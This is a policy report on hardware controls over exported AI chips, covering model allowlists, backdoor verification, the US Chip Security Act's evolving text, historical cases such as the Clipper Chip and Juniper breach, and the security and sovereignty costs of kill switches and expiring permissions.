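Lite Hash Rate shows that a vendor can make a chip treat one kind of work differently from another. It is weak evidence that a vendor could enforce a model allowlist, because limiting one algorithm is much easier. Nvidia had to recognise one published algorithm with an unusual pattern of memory use, and everything else ran normally. Under an allowlist, the chip would have to recognise every approved model and refuse the rest, including models the controlling party had never seen.

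Phones that run only approved apps seem to be a closer, though imperfect, precedent for restricting which models run. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that hardware in Apple's iPhone prevents people from installing unauthorised applications. This works because an app is a program whose signature the phone can check before running it. A model's weights, however, are data that a program reads. If an approved program can load any weights, its signature doesn't identify the model it is running.

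There is also no physical law that connects a model with how it looks to the chip, whereas a location check can rely on the speed of light. No signal can travel faster, so a timing check works even if the owner lies about where the chip is. Two language models of the same design can perform the same sequence of multiplications on different numbers, so their power use and memory traffic may be almost identical even if one of them is dangerous. A single model can also look different from one day to the next, since even rounding its weights to save memory changes what the chip stores.

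Existing chips collect figures that might help with monitoring. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest starting point but also the weakest against an adversary, since engineers designed them for debugging and users can reach them through the firmware. One promising signal is the share of multiply-and-add operations among all instructions, which tends to be high in AI work. Such signals help to tell AI from a weather simulation, or training from inference, but they give a foreign authority little basis for deciding whether the model in use is on its list.

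Scher and Thiergart suggest certifying whole jobs, which would remove the need to infer the model from its behaviour, but the firmware of today's AI chips does not enforce such certification.

### Why a buyer cannot prove that a backdoor is absent

Chinese state media demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia in 2025. Nvidia could not have given a complete proof even if the H20 had no backdoor, because that would require ruling out every hidden function in a chip with tens of billions of transistors and in all the firmware that runs on it. An investigator trying to show that a backdoor exists would need only one working example.

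A buyer cannot rule out a hidden function by testing the chip from outside. Suppose the function acts only when the chip receives one particular 128-bit number. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible numbers, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

Reviewers can learn more if they have access to source code, the form in which programmers write software. They can look for undocumented commands, careless mistakes and checks that might stop the chip. They then have to confirm that the chip runs the code they read, for instance by converting that code into machine code themselves and comparing the result with the file the vendor signed. Even if the two match, the conversion tool itself could be compromised. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture how such a tool could insert a backdoor that appeared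 nowhere in the source code.

Nvidia already publishes the source code of its Fleet Intelligence program, and customers can save a sample of the program's output. Buyers can use these to check that the program sends only measurements of the machine. The code does not show what the chip's firmware can do or what Nvidia does with the reports it receives.

An outside audit can cover more, including how a company protects its signing keys and who may approve an update. Its findings apply only to the versions and procedures the auditors examined, and the next update may change those. A buyer state could allow only reviewed updates onto its chips, but urgent security fixes would then have to wait for review.

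Inspecting the chip itself is the most direct and most expensive method. Specialists remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph them and compare the images with the design, which may reveal circuits that should not be there. The process destroys the chip, so the buyer has to assume that the remaining chips match the sample, and the comparison requires design files that a vendor would be reluctant to share. Some changes are also very hard to see. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described a way to sabotage a circuit by changing the electrical properties of its existing transistors, which an ordinary optical inspection would not reveal.

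These methods make hiding a backdoor riskier for the vendor, which could lose whole markets after a single discovery. A buyer can also reduce the harm from an undiscovered backdoor by isolating sensitive data centres, delaying updates and using chips from more than one supplier. Most of those precautions would do little against a disclosed allowlist built into the chip, which would block unapproved models even when the chip is offline.

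## What would the US Chip Security Act require, and who objects?

The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require checks that advanced AI chips sold abroad do not end up in countries such as China. No published version requires a kill switch or limits which models a chip may run, but the later versions do not clearly forbid a kill switch. Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December 2026, though congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which almost always becomes law.

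### How the text changed

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later, eight House members from both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House bill is nearly identical but gives the Defense Secretary no part in the studies that Commerce would carry out.

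Both bills gave Commerce 180 days to require that exported chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". Neither bill specified which methods would count, but a mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure.

In July 2025 a marked-up House draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to one year and listed acceptable methods. Representative Bill Huizenga, the Republican who leads the House bill, kept both changes in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a draft of 29 August intended for that year's defence bill. The list has three named methods:

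- on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's premises
- certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of the chips
- "ping-based" checks, which use timed signals

Commerce could also accept any other method that verified a chip's location with significant confidence, so from July 2025 onwards the bill did not necessarily require a tracker in every chip. If Commerce chose audits, someone would visit the data centre and count the chips.

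The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further rewrite of the bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's main provisions. Huizenga then prepared an amendment, dated 28 June, for the next defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| Version | Deadline for first checks | Permitted methods | Reporting duties | Further mechanisms |
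|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bills | 180 days | Location verification, with no list of methods | Export licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate |
| July and August 2025 drafts | One year | Audits, certification, timed signals or others | Same as May 2025 | Commerce must require improvements it identifies |
| March 2026 committee text | One year | Audits, timed signals and other options | Rules must require a report when a check cannot clear a chip | Commerce may require them |
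| June 2026 amendment | One year | Audits, certification, timed signals or others | Rules may require such a report | Commerce may require them |
| Final defence bill | Text not released by 5 December 2026 | | | |

The purpose also became narrower. The May 2025 bills directed Commerce to look for ways to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use of the chips. The corresponding line in the June 2026 amendment covers only detecting illegal diversion of the chips.

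Under the June amendment, a chip that fails its check would keep working. The failure would automatically lead to, at most, a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that enforces export controls, and Commerce could decide not to require the report. A network fault could trigger a report even if nobody had moved the chip, so the rules would have to give companies reasonable time to repair the check first. The Act therefore falls under location reporting, the weakest degree of control, although Commerce could also keep a record of who currently uses each chip.

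The 2025 versions let Commerce demand information for that record only from people with a US export licence or other authorisation. The June amendment adds anyone involved in the chips' design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security, which could include a local contractor who guards a foreign data centre.

Buyer states would have little influence over the rules. The June amendment requires Commerce to consult chip companies, technical experts, universities and US agencies, but not foreign governments. Its requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States. A company without a US headquarters or parent could certify its own chips only if Commerce considered it reliable, so a state-owned data centre in Indonesia would need Commerce's approval to do so. Commerce could also impose stricter checks on some regions or companies, partly to serve US "foreign policy objectives".

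In its one allowance for foreign law, the amendment would require Commerce to explain how its rules apply in countries whose laws protect privacy or require data to stay within their borders, and to be flexible where those laws call for it. A country could use this provision to argue for local audits instead of signals sent to a server abroad, but not to refuse checks altogether.

### Whether the Act permits a kill switch

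The May 2025 bills came closest to requiring remote shutdown. They told Commerce to study "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip is doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of chips that someone had acquired illicitly. Disabling a smuggled chip would be an obvious example of such a modification. If the Secretary of Commerce found a mechanism appropriate, the Secretary would have had to require it on exported chips within two years of completing the study.

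Workload verification could have become compulsory in the same way. Commerce would have learned something about how foreign owners used their chips, but nobody would have gained the power to stop a particular use. The bills did not mention approved models or limits on what a lawful owner could run.

By August 2025, the list of things to study included neither workload verification nor modifying a chip's functionality. The July and August drafts also added a clause about kill switches, which remains in the June 2026 amendment. It says that "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require, among other things, mechanisms that may hinder what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

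The clause is weaker than it looks. Because it uses the word "direct", it would establish only that Congress had not ordered Commerce to require kill switches, and would not forbid Commerce from requiring them. Elsewhere, the June amendment says that the Secretary "may" require enhanced mechanisms after a study, which must cover any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A future administration could argue that a kill switch is such a method. The amendment also leaves Commerce's other export-control powers unchanged.

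That argument might well fail in court. All the methods the amendment names detect whether a chip has gone missing, and a judge could decide that any additions must be of the same kind. It would also be odd for Congress to single out kill switches in a disclaimer if it meant to let Commerce require them. The drafters probably did not mean to allow kill switches. But a buyer state that wants certainty would need an explicit ban on the Secretary requiring them, and no published version contains that ban.

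The same reasoning applies to limits on workloads. A chip that refused some models would have less functionality, so under the clause the Act does not direct Commerce to require an allowlist. Commerce would find an allowlist harder to justify than a kill switch, because the June amendment is about chips that reach the wrong country, while an allowlist would restrict owners who bought their chips legally and kept them where they were allowed to be.

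### Foster's plan for operating licences

Representative Bill Foster, the lead Democrat on the House version of the Chip Security Act, has wanted stronger controls from the start. The legislation he outlined to Reuters in May 2025 would have required US regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and stopping unlicensed ones from starting up, but the Act includes only the tracking.

Foster has since announced a separate bill that would require a valid licence to operate an advanced GPU. This licence would apply for as long as the chip is in use, unlike an export licence, which a seller needs before shipping a chip. Revoking an export licence after the chip has arrived does not stop the chip from running.

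Such a licensing system would deter smuggling much more effectively than location reports, which only show officials that a chip is missing, because a smuggled chip would be worth little without a licence. But lawful buyers would depend on the same system. A hospital network in a friendly country could lose the use of its chips through a clerical error, an attack on the licensing server or a dispute between its government and Washington.

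How serious this would be depends on choices that Foster's brief description leaves open. A permanent licence, checked once when the owner installs the chip, would give Washington much less leverage than one that expired every month. The effect would also depend on whether chips inside the United States needed licences, and whether a licence could carry conditions on use. If it could, and the chip enforced them, the system would start to resemble a model allowlist, which Foster has not proposed.

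Foster's plan makes the kill-switch clause less reassuring to a foreign government, because a later Congress could pass his bill and override the clause even if its wording stayed the same. Supporters of the Chip Security Act can fairly reply that a second bill would need its own majority, and that Congress could pass an operating licence law without first passing a location law. Still, the signed firmware and chip register built for the location checks would make a licensing system easier to set up.

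### Would the checks lead to more exports?

The sponsors mainly want to stop smuggling. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argues that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that the Chinese military won't get them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, adds that the bill would carry out the location verification proposed in President Trump's AI Action Plan. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the best US AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If that is right, smuggled chips will become more valuable to Chinese buyers each year.

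Other supporters say that location checks would let the United States export more chips. They include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaign arm of an AI safety research group, and firms that sell location tracking and would profit from a mandate. Their reasoning is plausible, because an official who can't tell whether chips in Malaysia will stay there has good reason to refuse a large order, and a reliable check would remove some of that reason. A buyer state might then have to accept a modest loss of privacy to get chips at all.

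The bill has never guaranteed buyers easier access to chips in exchange for accepting the checks, and the latest version promises less than earlier ones. The May 2025 bills opened with a statement that the checks might allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to international partners. The August draft kept that statement and directed Commerce to develop faster licensing for chips with improved mechanisms. The June 2026 amendment omits both. Commerce would have to send Congress any recommendations it had for more flexible export rules, but it would not have to make any. Buyers would therefore be subject to the checks even if officials never eased their access.

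The Semiconductor Industry Association doubts that tracking would work and, like Nvidia, fears that US companies would lose trust and sales. Its feasibility objection is weak against the current text, because the June amendment requires only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to chips, and allows audits. Nvidia's own location software weakens the objection further. The industry would have a stronger case on cost. Sending auditors to data centres in dozens of countries is feasible, but someone has to pay for it, and buyers of Chinese chips would not face these audits.

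The worry about trust has more evidence behind it. China's regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia, so the bill helped a foreign government cast doubt on a US product before anyone had voted on it. But the checks are meant above all to keep chips out of China, so China's reaction is a poor guide to how India or the Gulf states would behave.

The drafters included a waiver to address the risk of losing customers. Under the June amendment, Commerce could drop any requirement that placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and was inconsistent with national security, but only if its other export-control powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed figures. Because the waiver would protect US companies from losing a market, a buyer state that objected to the checks on principle could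 benefit from it only by buying enough chips elsewhere to worry US officials.

Few foreign governments have reacted publicly to the bill, and China has objected most clearly. The others' silence is weak evidence of consent, because the bill is not yet law, its rules could be lenient toward close allies, and a government hoping for a large shipment of US chips has little to gain from arguing with Congress over a draft. The bill's provision on privacy and data laws suggests that its drafters expected some conflict.

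### Critics who want a stronger bill

Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal background, makes two practical criticisms from the other side, the first about audits. The March text calls them "periodic", which would allow an auditor to announce each visit well in advance. A company could then bring in borrowed chips for the count or move incriminating equipment out. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by adding random or short-notice visits to their scheduled ones. The June amendment still says "periodic", though Commerce could write unannounced visits into its rules.

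Unannounced visits would make the audits much better at catching smugglers, but harder for a buyer state to accept. An inspector has to enter a building that may hold government or commercial secrets, while a timed signal only has to reach a server. Some states might therefore prefer the signal, even though it sounds more like a backdoor.

The delays are the other problem. Under the May 2025 bills, any further mechanisms could have taken up to three years to become compulsory, one for the study and two for the requirement. The later texts allow up to two years for each, so improvements found in the first study might not be compulsory until four years after enactment. Rehman suspects industry pressure led to the longer schedule. Commerce could move faster, but if it took the full four years, the improved checks would arrive in late 2030, several chip generations from now.

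Rehman would also make the record of chips and their users compulsory, because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. A state worried about sovereignty has reason to be cautious about this, because a register built to catch smugglers could later show a controlling party which chips to bring under an allowlist, even though the buyer had agreed only to the register.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

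The committee vote in March was unanimous. Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026), which reproduces the entries for that meeting, lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0, and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the same figure. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) instead reported a voice vote, in which members call out their votes and nobody counts them. The recorded count is better evidence, but both accounts could be accurate, since committees often take a voice vote first and a recorded one later in the same meeting.

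Bloomberg Law linked the committee's urgency to the previous week's indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accused of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. A scandal at Nvidia added to the pressure in the autumn. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November over national security concerns. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that two House committees interviewed him on 1 December and that he was due before the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

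Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to add three export-control bills to the defence bill. The best known of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

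In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress in November to pass the defence bill without the chip measures, to avoid harming the US chip industry. Attaching the measures to the bill makes them much harder to stop, because a member who dislikes them would have to vote against the whole defence budget framework, and the president would have to veto it.

Congressional leaders expected to release the combined text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president would have to sign it. Until the text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it keeps the kill-switch clause or the June amendment's allowances for foreign privacy laws. If it keeps the one-year deadline and becomes law before the new year, Commerce would have to require the first checks by the end of 2027.

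## Would built-in controls make the chips less secure?

A control that lets someone abroad stop AI chips or decide which models they run would make the chips less secure, because anyone who took control of it could disrupt many owners at once. A function that only reports a chip's location adds much less risk. Outsiders have exploited access that companies or governments built for someone else, although most documented cases involve eavesdropping rather than shutdown.

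### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia set out the security argument in August 2025, days after China summoned the company over alleged backdoors. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the argument to David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber calls a kill switch a gift to hackers, which assumes they could take over a control meant for a government. He also calls it a permanent flaw, since owners cannot remove what the maker has wired into the chip. It would also be a single point of failure. Engineers normally layer safeguards so that one broken part does not bring down the whole system, but if every chip of a type obeyed the same switch, one break could reach all of them.

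Much of Reber's language is about secret controls, which disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. The operating licences that Foster and researchers have proposed would be public. Disclosing the controls is more honest, but a thief can use a disclosed control just as well as a hidden one, so Reber's argument still applies.

Reber may overstate how much is at risk. He lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the machines that contain Nvidia GPUs, but most proposals cover only powerful AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Legislators can choose to include other chips, however, and the Senate's May 2025 bill would have covered a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*.

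The claim that hardware flaws are permanent is partly right. Reber mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that became public in 2018. Vendors reduced the danger with software updates, some of which slowed the machines down. A flaw in the startup code that a manufacturer permanently builds into a chip is harder to correct. Researchers published one the same year in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch console, and no update could repair the consoles already sold. Anyone with physical access to one of those consoles could use the flaw to run unapproved software. A similar mistake in an AI chip could let people bypass an allowlist on a whole generation of hardware.

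### The Clipper Chip

Reber's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in access for the police. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that in 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T switched to the new chip, and the government promised to buy a large number of the devices. Manufacturers had another reason to cooperate, because they could export Clipper products freely, while US law treated other strong encryption as a munition that needed an arms licence to export.

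The design relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a secret key. Each chip had its own key, and the government stored a copy in two halves. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that one half went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury Department. An official at one agency could not rebuild the key alone.

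For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key to encrypt the conversation. The chip then encrypted the temporary key with its own key, added its serial number and a short check code, and sent all three at the start of the call as a "Law Enforcement Access Field". Police who had recorded the call could read the serial number and ask both agencies for their halves of the chip's key. They could then use the rebuilt key to recover the temporary key and decrypt the conversation.

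To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call until a valid field arrived. But it did not have the other chip's key, so it could not check whether the part the police needed was genuine. It could verify only the 16-bit check code, which had 65,536 possible values. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed in 1994 that a user could keep trying false fields until one passed, and so use the government's strong encryption without giving the government access to the call.

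NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* followed in June 1994. The agency pointed out that the method did not expose anyone's conversations and that it took 28 minutes, too long to set up a phone call. It also expected people who wanted to avoid wiretaps to choose something simpler, such as another encryption device.

NIST was right that the flaw did not endanger users, because Blaze's method let owners escape the control. Reber obscures this in his short account of Clipper when he writes that researchers found flaws that malicious parties could use for tampering, which suggests that outsiders could have turned the chip against its owners. Blaze does argue that the growing store of keys would have been a very attractive target for eavesdroppers, but Clipper never became common enough to test this, and only AT&T made a full product with it.

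The public reaction was hostile, and only two of the 320 comments NIST received on the plan were positive. Companies worried mostly about foreign sales. Representative Maria Cantwell, whose district was home to Microsoft, warned that foreign buyers would refuse products with a snooping capability that only US agents could use (Computer-Mediated Communication Magazine, 1994).

In 1996 the administration proposed that private companies hold the keys, and it offered looser export limits to firms that would build in key recovery. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to work on key recovery. But in 1997 the OECD, a group of 29 mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. The US government then gave up the policy, and in 1999 it lifted almost all limits on exporting retail encryption.

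Historians disagree about what ended the Clipper chip. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the chip. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved and concluded that fear of losing foreign markets was decisive, while technical criticism had at most a minor effect. Their timing argument is persuasive, because the government pursued other forms of key escrow for three years after Blaze's paper. But they also quote Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, who recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's claim about lost sales. Fear of losing foreign buyers was enough to defeat the policy, whether or not those buyers would have stayed away.

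### Cases in which outsiders captured access

The firewall maker Juniper Networks had a more serious failure. Firewalls protect a network from outside traffic, and many of Juniper's also encrypted connections between offices. From 2008, Juniper's products included Dual EC, an algorithm designed by the NSA, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office (*Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*). Dual EC produced the unpredictable numbers that encryption needs. It used a fixed constant, and whoever chose that constant could keep a matching secret that made the numbers predictable and the encrypted traffic readable.

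In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced the constant with their own. Juniper then distributed the altered software in official releases until December 2015. Ordinary testing could not reveal the change, because the numbers looked equally random with either constant. Juniper's general counsel later blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", CyberScoop reports. Investigators suspected that hackers backed by the Chinese government carried out at least part of the intrusion.

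Nobody has shown that the NSA or anyone else held the secret that matched Juniper's original constant, so this may not be a case of access built for an authorised party. It is still a warning for chip designers, because the intruders only had to change which secret opened a way in that already existed.

A chip with an allowlist would contain a similar value, the public key that determines whose approvals it accepts. If designers put that key in firmware, an intruder at the vendor could replace it through an official update. If they fix it permanently in the chip, an intruder cannot change it, but the approving body cannot replace it either if someone steals the matching signing key. Designers can reduce this problem by building in several keys that the chip can retire one at a time, but this helps only until the spare keys run out.

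The 2024 breach of US telephone companies is a larger but less clear case. A 1994 law requires these companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that hackers backed by the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, compromised hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found that the hackers had copied information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. They may also have been after the surveillance programmes themselves, according to ABC News' *Investigation into Chinese hacking reveals 'broad and significant' spying effort, FBI says*. The official findings do not establish that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems or could start their own wiretaps. The networks also had other weaknesses. Gallagher (2026)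 reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the US government was warned about them years earlier.

A clearer case occurred in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when unknown intruders switched on wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's exchanges and listened to calls on about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

The intruders in all of these cases wanted information, so the cases are most relevant to chips that report on their use and less relevant to chips that someone can switch off. A small case involving cars in Texas is closer to the second kind. Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealership that keeps a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Some dealerships install similar devices, which stop a car from starting if the buyer misses payments. In 2010, a former employee of a dealership in Austin used a colleague's login to disable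 more than 100 customers' cars or set off their horns.

### How far the replies go

Supporters of controls can correctly reply that some of the risk already exists, because vendors hold signing keys today. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows software, which criminals used to make malware look genuine. There is no public evidence that the group obtained the keys for GPU firmware, but if it had, the danger would have existed without any government control.

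This reply works best for location reporting, which can use existing signed firmware and chip keys. It is less convincing for use reporting, because someone would have to store a new and revealing record of what each owner does. It is weak for an operating licence. A vendor may use its firmware key only a few times a year and can keep it offline the rest of the time, and data-centre operators can test an update before they install it. But a regulator that issued a separate 30-day licence for each of a million chips would have to sign more than 33,000 a day, so it would need to keep its key in a system that runs constantly. An allowlist would require fewer signatures because one approval can cover every chip, but a false approval can therefore affect all of them.

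Another reply is that a chip can report its location without giving anyone the power to disable it, as Nvidia's own read-only software shows. Reber's argument against kill switches therefore applies to location reporting only if a missing report would stop the chip.

Location reporting still carries some risk. A stolen list of data centres could help a spy or a military planner. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location, although this would mostly harm the regulator. Reporting how chips are used does not require a power to disable them either, but a leak could reveal trade secrets, such as when a company is training a new model. Licences and allowlists cannot be defended as requiring no power to disable, because they work by stopping chips or models from running.

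Supporters also point to phones, which an owner can locate, lock or erase remotely. Reber answers that these features are optional and under the user's control. That distinction matters for all four degrees. Owners could choose to report their chips' location or activity, and stop if they no longer trusted the recipient. They could also use a licence to make stolen chips worthless, or an allowlist to keep hospital staff from running untested models. Controls that the owner can override are safer for the owner, but they cannot enforce rules against the owner, because a smuggler would grant the licence and a government breaking an agreement would approve whatever it wanted to run.

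Some of the same technology would make chips more secure. Secure boot stops outsiders from loading altered firmware, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links between chips could protect model weights and training data from theft. Owners can have these protections without giving anyone else a licence key.

### What a thief could do with an allowlist key

A thief with the approving body's signing key could approve a forbidden model, and every chip that trusted the key would then run it for anyone who had the weights and access to the chips. The most likely customer would be a chip owner trying to escape the restriction. Other states might not notice, because the chips would accurately report that they were running a model with a valid signature. One defence would be to keep a public log of approvals and build the chips to reject any approval missing from it. The thief would then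 have to publish the false approval where inspectors could see it.

The thief could also try to block permitted models. If each approval were permanent, the thief could not use the stolen key to cancel it. But if the approving body can withdraw models by issuing a new list, the thief could sign a false list that left out the models used by banks and hospitals. Every chip that loaded the false list would then refuse to run those models. An isolated data centre would keep working until its staff loaded the list. O'Gara and colleagues warn that successful attacks could cause significant harm once essential services depend on AI.

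A false approval mainly harms the states that rely on the restriction, while a false list harms the chips' owners, whose security is Reber's concern. A careless employee could also harm the owners by leaving a model off the list, and the rightful holder of the key could do so on purpose.

Recovery would be slow in both cases. The approving body would have to make the chips stop trusting the stolen key, which would also cancel every genuine approval signed with it. To keep permitted models running, it would first have to sign those approvals again with a new key and deliver them to data centres around the world.

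### What happens when permissions expire

Permissions that expire create a danger even if nothing is stolen. When a chip's permission runs out, the chip stops whether the approving body refused to renew it or merely lost its internet connection, since the chip cannot distinguish between the two.

The Firefox browser accepts only add-ons that Mozilla has signed, much as a restricted chip would accept only approved models. In May 2019, Mozilla mistakenly let a certificate behind those signatures expire. Browsers around the world disabled nearly all of their add-ons, including some that protected users' privacy, even though nobody had attacked Mozilla and nothing was wrong with the add-ons themselves. Mozilla began sending out a fix within a day.

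The approving body can reduce this risk by renewing permissions well before they expire. Suppose each permission lasts V days and chips renew theirs every R days. If the approving body goes offline, the first chips stop after V − R days and the last after V days. With 30-day permissions and weekly renewal, all chips keep running for 23 days. With one-day permissions and hourly renewal, the first chips stop after 23 hours.

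Permissions that last longer protect owners from outages but weaken the restriction. If the approving body learns that a model is dangerous, an owner who refuses to load the new list can keep running the model for up to V days. A body worried about fast-moving dangers would want a short V, but would then have to keep its service running almost without interruption.

Large training runs would be disrupted before most chips had stopped. Thousands of chips usually work in sync on the same calculation, so if a few drop out, the operator has to pause the run and restart it from a saved copy.

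An attacker could stop chips without the signing key. If the approving body's servers were kept offline for more than V − R days, chips would start to stop working in every country that used them. Owners could do little to defend themselves. T-Mobile removed the Chinese hackers from its network in 2024 by cutting the cable of a compromised system, SC Media reports, but disconnecting a restricted chip would only block the next permission it needs to keep running. A hospital could ask for a year's permissions in advance, but a government planning to break the agreement could do the same.

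## What power would a foreign party gain by deciding which models run?

A foreign party that decided which models a country's AI chips could run would also decide much of what that country's ministries, hospitals and companies could do with AI. The sovereignty objection is about that power, so it has to be judged on the assumption that the control works exactly as designed.

### A ministry that needs approval for its own model

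Suppose an education ministry downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public), adapts it to the national language, trains it further on school textbooks, and corrects it when teachers report mistakes. Each correction produces a new version, which the ministry's chips won't run until the foreign body has signed it. Ansari cites an estimate that further training of this kind typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, so the body could expect many new versions from every country it covered.

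Delay alone would matter. If the ministry finishes a version every four weeks and approval takes ten, the version in classrooms is always between 10 and 14 weeks old. A mistake that the ministry can fix in days would stay in use for at least ten weeks. The body could approve small changes quickly, but a little further training can remove a model's safeguards, so it would have a legitimate reason to review even small changes slowly.

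The body could also refuse a version outright. Because no test can show that a model lacks every dangerous ability, the body could nearly always give a technical reason for refusing, and the ministry would find it hard to tell whether the real motive was caution or politics. The country's own courts could not order the body to reverse its decision.

An approval could also end after schools had come to rely on the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a processor to AI chips that could report on their use or enforce rules about it. The paper explains that a remote off-switch works reliably only through permissions that expire, because the chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block an order to stop, but cannot make an expired permission valid again.

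The controlling party's own companies would probably get their models approved more easily, even without deliberate favouritism. Their engineers would know the reviewers and the tests, and the reviewers could read the models' answers without a translator. If a foreign company's language model passed review in two weeks and the ministry's took ten, many schools would choose the foreign one. Ansari also warns that established AI companies could capture a central regulator of computing and use it against academic and open-source work.

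If the ministry applied for approval, the body would learn that it had a new model, when the model was ready and how well it scored. The body would learn this even with the tests that Petrie and colleagues describe, which would hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. They report that others have built a prototype of such tests. If approval depended on filtering the training data, the ministry might have to show the data as well.

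The controlling party could threaten any of these things in an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs or fishing rights. Even without a threat, a government whose tax office was waiting for an approval would hesitate to vote against the controlling party at the United Nations.

Petrie and colleagues note that general rules are harder to aim at one user than licences for individual chips, so a list that applied equally to every country would seem to offer some protection. But Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that states with enough votes could write a rule that throttled a model used mainly by one country, perhaps to settle a political disagreement or force that country to share technology. A model adapted to a national language would be especially vulnerable to such a rule, because blocking it would inconvenience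 hardly anyone abroad.

### Why an expiring permission is stronger than an export ban

An export ban stops deliveries, while an expiring permission affects chips the buyer already has. If a state owns 100,000 chips and adds 20,000 a year, all 100,000 keep running after the supplier's government bans exports. Some will fail over the years and the rest will fall behind newer chips, but no hospital loses its service on the day of the ban, so the state has time to negotiate or find another supplier.

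Now suppose every chip needs a permission that its owner must renew every 90 days. This is close to the three months that Petrie and colleagues suggest as an interval for compulsory firmware updates. If the controlling party stops renewing and the expiry dates fall evenly across the period, about 1,100 chips stop each day. For a state with S chips and permissions that last V days, the number still running after t days is:

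chips still running = S × (1 − t/V)

About 66,700 chips are left after 30 days, about 33,300 after 60 days, and none after 90 days. The export ban would take five years to keep the state from acquiring 100,000 chips.

The controlling party's power also depends on how long each permission lasts. By the same formula, about 75,300 chips would still be running after 90 days if permissions lasted one year. If permissions never expired, the controlling party would have little more than the power to ban exports.

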